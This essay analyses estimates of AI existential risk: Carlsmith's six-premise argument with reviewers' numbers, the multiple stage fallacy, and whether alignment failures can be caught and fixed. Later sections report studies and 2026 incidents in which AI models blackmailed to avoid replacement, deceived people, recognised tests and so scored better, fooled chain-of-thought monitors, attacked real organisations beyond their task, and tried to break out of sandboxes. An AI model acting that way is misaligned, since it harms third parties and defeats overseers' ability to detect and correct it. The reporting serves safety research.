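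Few panellists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The scenarios they had to read took up most of three and a half pages, and at least one panellist, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question. Some may have given their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, so nobody can be sure what the average measures.

The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also trusts the panel as a group more than any one member. titotal accepted that scorable forecasts are useful and that this was only one of 18 questions, but wanted the institute to ask for the experts' own probabilities as well. That would have added one question, and the answers would have given readers the information most of them wanted.

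### Whether the numbers have any basis

Some critics think that better questions would not help, because nobody has the information needed to answer them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that people who forecast existential risk from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk, who quotes them, contrasts these forecasts with estimates of the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash. Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and plane crash estimates on a century of accidents. There is no such record for AI, which has never caused an extinction. She adds that an average of many baseless numbers is also baseless.

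Hubinger's "more than 10%" drew the same complaint in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that a percentage from a company's head of alignment science implies both expertise and evidence. He thought most people who heard it would mistake a personal judgment for a professional estimate. Gold objects to publishing a number that has no data behind it, but he has no objection to public warnings about AI and accepts that probabilities can help someone compare and revise beliefs.

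AI Impacts concedes much of this, saying that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and that readers should treat them as rough estimates. It still thinks they are worth collecting, for two reasons. The surveys disproved the frequent claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. And governments have to guess how dangerous a technology is, whether they decide to regulate it or leave it alone.

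The critics are right that these figures can't support fine distinctions, but their argument applies equally to very low estimates. If nobody has grounds for saying 10%, the same is true of 0.01%, which is roughly what a government assumes when it ignores the risk. Gold's alternative, to warn people without numbers, would hide large disagreements, because a person who believes the chance is 1% and a person who believes it is 90% could both say "AI could kill everyone."

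People can easily drop an estimate's conditions when they repeat it. Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, but Shendruk's article at one point describes it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, about six years too early.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much an expert knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the strength of the evidence against one.

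Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

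For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups could have held these views:

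| Group | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but in this example they agree exactly about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. The sceptics think they have good reasons to expect safety, while the concerned group thinks almost nothing is known either way. A reassuring experiment might matter a great deal to the concerned group, and evidence of danger might be new to both.

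The example shows only what is mathematically possible. Lohn thinks the two groups probably did differ in Belief, because the concerned group was swayed by cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct.

Combining experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both mean that they know nothing about the rest, and their evidence is independent, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 32%. If both mean that the remaining probability is the chance of no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4%. An analyst who had only the two percentages couldn't tell which result was right.

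Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that his method is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable". Experts also have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. But his two extra questions would be easy to ask, and the answers would distinguish someone who says 10% because of a specific argument from someone who says it because they have no idea. Experts could still disagree about what counts as evidence. Someone who accepts Soares's analogy with evolution would enter a higher number for C than someone who thinks the analogy is worthless.

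## How small differences at each step become large ones

Many estimates of AI risk come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen. Ana's estimate used three factors, but an author could split the same scenario into six steps or twenty. Two people who give fairly similar answers at each step can then reach very different final estimates.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Someone who gives each step 60% gets 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Both might describe every step as "probable", but their final estimates differ by a factor of more than 11 because the 1.5-fold difference at each step compounds. With 20 steps, they would differ by a factor of over 3,000.

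As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, this multiplication does not require the steps to be independent, but any other route to catastrophe has to be added. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is misaligned, and p₄ that people cannot correct it even though it is well aligned. If all four are 50%, the misaligned route contributes 12.5% and the well-aligned but uncorrectable route adds about 6%. Omitting the second route would lower the total by a third.

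### Carlsmith's six premises

In the best-known estimate of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 through seeking power that nobody meant it to have. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

1. **Timelines (65%).** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. The AI also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people.
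2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
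6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. He put the chance that alignment would be difficult at only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and thought that training systems not to seek power might help a lot. He also saw a big difference between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control.

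He warned readers not to take the total too seriously. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%. He could have doubled the original figure without changing his mind dramatically about any premise, by raising the probabilities of the first five by 6 to 12 points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%.

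### Where his reviewers part

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains responses from 12 people who had read the report, most of whom put their own numbers on its premises. Carlsmith later added the median answers of 21 superforecasters. The reviews date from 2021 to 2023, so they are more useful for showing how the estimates differ than for showing what these people believe now.

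| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
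| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
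| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected such systems by about 2030, gave probabilities that multiply to 44%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's multiply to 0.5%, 84 times lower, although none of his individual answers is even five times lower than Kokotajlo's. They differ most on disempowerment. Aschenbrenner thought people could usually correct a misbehaving system with the help of other AIs, better security and control of computing power. He also gave only a 50% chance that losing power would be a catastrophe, because the AIs' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours.

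The pattern is similar across the group. David Thorstad and Anonymous 2 are excluded here because their tiny numbers would distort any comparison. Among the other ten reviewers, the five more worried ones, who had the highest totals, gave higher average answers than the other five for timelines (73% against 42%), alignment difficulty (75% against 43%), high-impact failures (84% against 52%), disempowerment (77% against 53%) and catastrophe (96% against 69%). The two groups barely differed on incentives (79% against 74%). Each of the worried group's averages is less than twice the other group's, but multiplying all six gives 27% for the worried group and 2.5% for the other.

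The less worried reviewers also disagree about why the risk is low. David Wallace doubted that the systems would exist by 2070. The first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer, was 90% sure they would, but expected early warnings to prevent serious failures. Evidence that powerful AI was arriving sooner would have changed Wallace's estimate a lot and the engineer's hardly at all. Each reviewer's overall estimate is the product of the probabilities at each step, so one low probability is enough to make it low. The most worried reviewers had to agree about nearly every step, because a high estimate requires high probabilities throughout.

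Removing the timelines premise can change who looks more worried. Wallace's overall estimate is 2% and Carlsmith's is 5%, but if the systems become possible by 2070, Wallace's implies a risk of about 20% and Carlsmith's about 8%. Ben Garfinkel's 0.4% rises only to about 1.4%, so most of his optimism was about what would happen after such AI became possible. He thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

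The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including alignment difficulty. Their median probabilities for those three multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his estimates. For the last three, the products are 0.5% for them and 25% for him. Most of their optimism was about people's ability to contain or survive the failures, so their overall estimate of 1% is not evidence that alignment is easy. That 1% differs from the product of their six medians, 0.2%, because the median of individual forecasters' totals need not equal the product of their median answers.

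Thorstad's total, about one in five million, depends mostly on his estimates of 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Replacing these with Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise the total to 0.7%. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AIs would seek power, and doubted that people could lose power permanently.

The reviewers are not a representative sample. Carlsmith explained in the discussion under the reviews that some were invited because they were likely to disagree with him in one direction or the other. The table is therefore better evidence of where informed readers can disagree than of how often they do.

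### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe happens only if every premise is true. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that this structure lowers the estimate. If people give each premise about 50% to sound reasonably uncertain, six premises yield about 1.6% and three yield 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the number of premises.

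Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by adding a version with only three premises. He also restated the argument in terms of survival to address a different problem, that people may give any claim a low probability because it seems more virtuous to be sceptical. Humanity would avoid this catastrophe if the systems weren't possible by 2070 (35%), or if there were no strong incentives to build them (20%), and so on through the six premises. This gave about a 95% chance of survival. Soares pointed out that it was the same calculation turned around, since any one of six things going right was still enough for survival.

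Soares suggested a different argument, in which survival requires several conditions to all hold. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers. Choosing moderate probabilities can produce optimism or pessimism, depending on which outcome a person breaks into steps.

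The weakness of Soares's example is the word "need". Carlsmith replied that humanity would have some chance of surviving even with less than 20 years, or with a less competent research community. Suppose that missing one or more of the three requirements led to catastrophe only 40% of the time. The chance of survival would then be:

22.5% + 77.5% × 60% = 69%

The three original probabilities haven't changed, but survival has gone from unlikely to likely.

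Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) later gave a longer list in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thought ruin was more than 90% likely within our lifetimes, and called the scenarios "disjunctive" because any one of many failures could be enough to cause it. To avoid ruin, he argued, a leading developer must have enough time to align its system, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. He accepted that some conditions could substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make international coordination unnecessary. titotal objected in a comment that Soares had assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith treats that as a separate premise and gives it a 40% probability.

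A conjunctive argument for doom can still give a high number. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive the next few thousand years:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity.
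- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has dangerous goals.

Any one of the four survival stories would be enough to prevent doom, so doom requires all four to fail. The risk of doom is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of working after the others have failed, and 41% if each has a 20% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think each story has serious problems, and that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in them to rule out a significant risk.

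Whether doom or survival has more requirements depends on facts about the world, including whether developers get repeated attempts. Someone who expects many chances to correct a mistake will list everything that must go wrong, while someone who expects a single mistake to be fatal will list everything that must go right.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky named the error that Soares suspected. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. At 50% each, the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

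Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how much his opinion of Trump should change if Trump passed the early stages. A candidate who has already won four times is probably stronger than Silver first believed, so the later probabilities should be higher. Yudkowsky also said that people often forget there may be several ways to reach an outcome, and that they avoid numbers like 90% because they sound overconfident. A sceptic can exploit that reluctance to make almost any event look improbable by adding more stages.

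His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw no significant alternative route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having already been surprised several times. But two examples couldn't show that the method usually fails, and he noted that people often use it successfully to estimate what share of potential customers will complete every stage of a process. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that the tournament's top forecasters had used the method all the time.

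Carlsmith accepted the danger but thought that some claims do have many parts. His example was a prediction that a particular person would win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark was eating them. Treating this as one event would hide how unlikely it is. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended a staged estimate in a similar way, arguing that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, criticised that estimate in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

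The reviewers' estimates give some idea of the size of the effect. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of per cent, and he thought the long chain might have biased him downwards. Kokotajlo's answers multiplied to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he had tried to correct for this bias. Soares got 69% from six steps and 77% from three. Carlsmith got about 5% either way, though he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

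In these cases, splitting the question changed the answer by a factor of about five at most. The difference between 0.4% and 2% matters, but a factor of five can't explain the nearly 200-fold gap between Garfinkel's and Soares's estimates. Soares blamed the method for much of Carlsmith's low figure of 5%, but he also thought the gap between that and his own 77% was large enough to imply significant disagreement about AI itself.

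### One belief behind several steps

A single belief can affect someone's estimate at every step. A person who thinks of advanced AI as a tool may doubt that it will make its own plans, hide its faults or resist correction, while someone who thinks of it as an agent may expect all three. Field found that experts cluster around these two views.

Suppose Clara thinks it equally likely that advanced AI will behave like an agent or like a tool. A catastrophe requires six steps, and she gives each a 90% chance if AI is an agent and 30% if it is a tool. Averaged over the two possibilities, each step has a 60% chance. If she multiplies 60% by itself six times, she gets about 5%. But her real estimate should be:

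50% × 0.9⁶ + 50% × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%

The 5% is wrong because the steps are not independent. If the first step happens, Clara should think AI is more likely to be an agent, which makes the next step more likely too. Her probabilities for the six steps, each given the ones before it, should be about 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 27%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had failed to make this adjustment.

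Of two people who are certain about the question that divides Clara, the one who is sure AI will be an agent gets 53%, and the optimist, who is sure it will be a tool, gets 0.07%, more than 700 times less. They appear to disagree about six separate things, but all six differences come from this one question. If the optimist became convinced that one step was 90% likely and changed nothing else, the estimate would rise only to 0.2%. If the same evidence convinced the optimist that AI was an agent, it would rise to 53%.

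Much of this gap comes from how certain people are. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that AI would be an agent would arrive at an estimate of about 5%, while someone who put that chance at 90% would arrive at about 48%. Even a small doubt about one's overall view of AI therefore keeps the estimate from being very low, however many steps the argument has.

Soares applied the same reasoning to survival in his 2022 post. He accepted that his requirements are correlated, since a civilisation able to solve one of the problems would probably be better at solving the others. He said his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. He remained pessimistic because he thought that chance was small. He had just watched governments mishandle the COVID-19 pandemic and expected them to do no better with warnings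 about AI.

The reviewers' answers also suggest that their estimates for different steps are linked. The six who put the chance that alignment is difficult at 65% or more gave disempowerment an average of 79%. The five who put it at 50% or less averaged 35%, or 44% without Thorstad. Everyone was supposed to assume that alignment was difficult before estimating the chance of disempowerment, so doubts about the earlier premise shouldn't have lowered the later answer. With only 11 people, the pattern could be chance, but a single outlook influencing both answers would also produce it.

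Carlsmith thinks a good argument should make such a common cause a separate premise. In his replies to Soares, he suggested that sudden progress in AI or general incompetence in human institutions might be such causes. But he saw no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. The best link he could find between those steps was the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff". Someone who saw Yudkowsky's predictions about the early steps come true would have reason to trust him about the later ones, even if the steps themselves were unrelated.

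## Whether near-human systems give usable feedback

Engineers learned to build safe bridges partly by studying the ones that fell down. Many optimists expect AI developers to learn in the same way, because models already misbehave in ways that do limited damage and that people can study. If they are right, alignment does not have to work the first time. Their argument depends on three claims:

- AI systems misbehave while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe.
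- People notice the misbehaviour and can work out its cause.
- Methods that correct one system also work on the stronger systems that follow it.

Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, argued that no new model will suddenly overpower everyone else, because models are expensive to train, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been "extremely smooth". People will therefore probably have a chance to study a slightly weaker system before a dangerous one appears. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike similarly expects an AI that can do alignment research to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, so developers can improve their safeguards at the same pace.

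Yudkowsky accepts that people can experiment on weak systems, but he argues in *AGI Ruin* that the experiments stop being possible when they matter most. Developers can study a weak system that turns out to be misaligned, but if the first system able to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to study it. Training done in safe conditions would therefore have to work in dangerous ones on the first attempt.

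Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could succeed at going rogue in it. A model sealed inside a test computer is on a safe input, but the same model in charge of an army might not be. Developers can repeat tests on safe inputs as often as they like, but they can't safely test an AI on a dangerous input, because a failure could be catastrophic. An AI that wanted power would also have a reason to behave well on safe inputs and wait for a dangerous one.

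In a 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano agreed that there would be a first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejected. They therefore disagreed mainly about how closely the last safe systems will resemble the first dangerous one. A sudden jump in capabilities would weaken the resemblance, but even gradual progress must eventually produce a dangerous system.

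### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose a developer's method has a 30% chance of producing an aligned system. With five independent attempts, she fails only if all five fail, so her chance of success is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

She may do better still if she learns from her mistakes. If each failure raises her chance on the next attempt by 10 percentage points, from 30% on the first to 70% on the fifth, she has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

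These figures assume that she notices every failure. Suppose she notices only half of them. When she misses one, she thinks she has succeeded, stops trying and puts the system to use. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of success, a 35% chance of a visible failure that lets her try again, and a 35% chance of a hidden failure that ends the process. Without any learning, her chance of success within five attempts is:

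30% × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 46%

More attempts would hardly help, because she would probably miss a failure before she needed them.

All the attempts could also share a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that her approach can't work on systems this capable, and that if it can, each attempt has a 60% chance of success. Her first attempt still has a 30% chance of success, but five attempts give her only a 49% chance, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

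| Assumption | One attempt | Five attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She notices every failure, and attempts are independent | 30% | 83% | 100% |
| She notices nine failures in ten | 30% | 73% | 81% |
| She notices half of the failures | 30% | 46% | 46% |
| She notices no failures | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| She notices every failure, but there is a 50% chance that a shared flaw defeats every attempt | 30% | 49% | 50% |
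| She notices every failure, but there is a 70% chance that a shared flaw defeats every attempt | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Two researchers could agree that a method has a 30% chance of working on each attempt and still disagree about the chance of eventual success, which is 30% with one attempt and 83% with five independent attempts. Yudkowsky expects only one attempt that counts. Hubinger worries more that people will stop noticing failures, which could remove most of the benefit of extra attempts.

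Developers also have to align each new generation of models. If a laboratory has a 95% chance of aligning each generation, and the chances are independent, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. But the chances may not be independent. Many researchers hope to use a model they trust to monitor the slightly stronger one that comes next, so that each success makes the next more likely. A misaligned model could instead make later success less likely. Researchers at Anthropic have warned that developers who trusted such a model might not notice it sabotaging their work.

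### Whether people can see the failures

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that trial and error works only while people have a reliable way to tell whether a model misbehaved ("ground truth"). Developers have found misaligned models, but he calls these the easy version of the problem because the models stated their bad intentions in their reasoning, hid them poorly, and misbehaved in fake scenarios that researchers could set up.

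He expects later models to hide their faults better, partly because they will be more capable and partly because they may imitate different characters. Models learn characters from human writing, including the scheming computers of science fiction, and he thinks blatant misbehaviour such as blackmail comes from imitating characters like these. Training a far more capable model may instead favour the model's best guess at how a real superintelligence would act. If that character were misaligned, it would be much harder to catch.

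Leike agrees that the present situation is unusually easy. He writes that once people can't understand what a model is doing, improving it will be like raising a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He is more hopeful than Hubinger about what developers can achieve before then, and his main evidence comes from automated auditing.

In an automated audit, researchers give one AI a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a model facing shutdown unless it harms people. This AI tries to get the tested model to misbehave, and another AI grades the result. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous about test results. Several companies' models cheated or lied, and most would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid replacement. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 deceived people at a record rate, though the company corrected most of this before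 the May release. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better in the audits than Opus 4, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

The improvement is good evidence for the optimists because it came while companies were greatly expanding training by trial and reward, which some researchers had expected to make models deceptive. But an audit measures only the failures that one AI provokes and another recognises. Leike himself calls the method very imperfect, though the best available.

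Audit scores can also improve because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does recognise. If it recognises 10% of all tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 36%. If a later version recognises 80%, the rate falls to 8%, even though that version behaves no better when it thinks it isn't being tested.

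Anthropic had some evidence that evaluation awareness was not the main cause of its progress in 2025. Its researchers found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and they removed it. The finished model was less aware and less misaligned. If it had behaved well mainly because it recognised tests, making it less aware should have worsened its scores. Leike concluded that evaluation awareness had a small effect compared with the real improvement. He said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

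Developers also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern at Anthropic that this method will become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hubinger called the failures of 2025 easy partly because models wrote down their misaligned reasoning, so the problem he predicted may be getting closer.

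Researchers can also examine the activity inside a model, which is called interpretability. Hubinger hopes this will still provide feedback after the model's behaviour stops being informative. A more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should be better at doing so without thinking about the test.

### Whether fixes carry over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of correcting one failure. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

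The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing a very similar temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% when they nearly tripled the amount of data.

They got the same improvement from examples in which the AI faced no dilemma itself but advised a user who asked about one. Its answers were thoughtful and in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. These examples took 3 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 85 million for the examples that resembled the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

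The advice examples also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits kept separate from the training. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it can remove a warning sign and leave most of the underlying problem in place.

Leike reported as a success that blackmail and similar behaviour had fallen to essentially zero starting with Sonnet 4.5. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic had trained that model on dilemmas similar to the test. In situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. The low test score for Opus 4.5 is therefore better evidence of a general improvement than the equally low score for Sonnet 4.5.

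The effects of other training methods also carried over to new situations. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories were related to blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitutional training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested fixes for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes still worked on a test that wasn't used to develop them, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This directly supports the optimists' third claim, but only for failures that people already know how to measure, and it isn't evidence about a model whose answers people can't grade.

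Lindsey is less encouraging about training in general. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, because Kutasov and colleagues found some training that generalized well and some that didn't. They also admit that they don't fully understand why their best methods work so well.

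The researchers could choose the better methods because they had separate tests whose results they could check. Without those tests, both the training that mainly removed the symptom and the training that carried over would have looked successful. The claim that fixes carry over therefore depends partly on people being able to see failures. If people can no longer check results against ground truth, they may also be unable to tell which fixes carry over.

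### The security incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI models attacked real people or organisations while researchers were testing the models' hacking skills. These incidents are a useful test of the optimists' argument because the models were capable enough to act alone for many hours and the attacks were not staged.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its models. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that outside computers installed, and then broke into a real company's database.

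The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and had also turned off the model's usual safeguards against hacking. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. It caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

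The incidents fit the claim that failures come early. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden their actions, or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The incidents give less support to the claim that people notice failures. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. One of the four incidents took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. AISI discovered its incident because security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, not through an alignment test.

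The failures were also hard to understand. In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever would let them continue. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability work found weak evidence that the model's statements did not always match its internal state.

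Reading a model's reasoning could make a failure harder to detect. In an Anthropic test, an AI monitor that reviews records after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Other safeguards did better, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

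Some of the investigations found a cause that people could act on. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It continued to interact with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

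In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 signs that its target was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target. Once about four signs had been added, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet when left to continue with all 16 signs, it carried on the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

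Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. A developer who only interviewed these models would have judged their behaviour much too favourably.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

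Anthropic then built simulated tests based on the incidents. In one, the model could solve a security exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, it could complete ordinary technical work only by breaking out of its restricted environment. The table lists the models in the order Anthropic used.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to break out of its environment |
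|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

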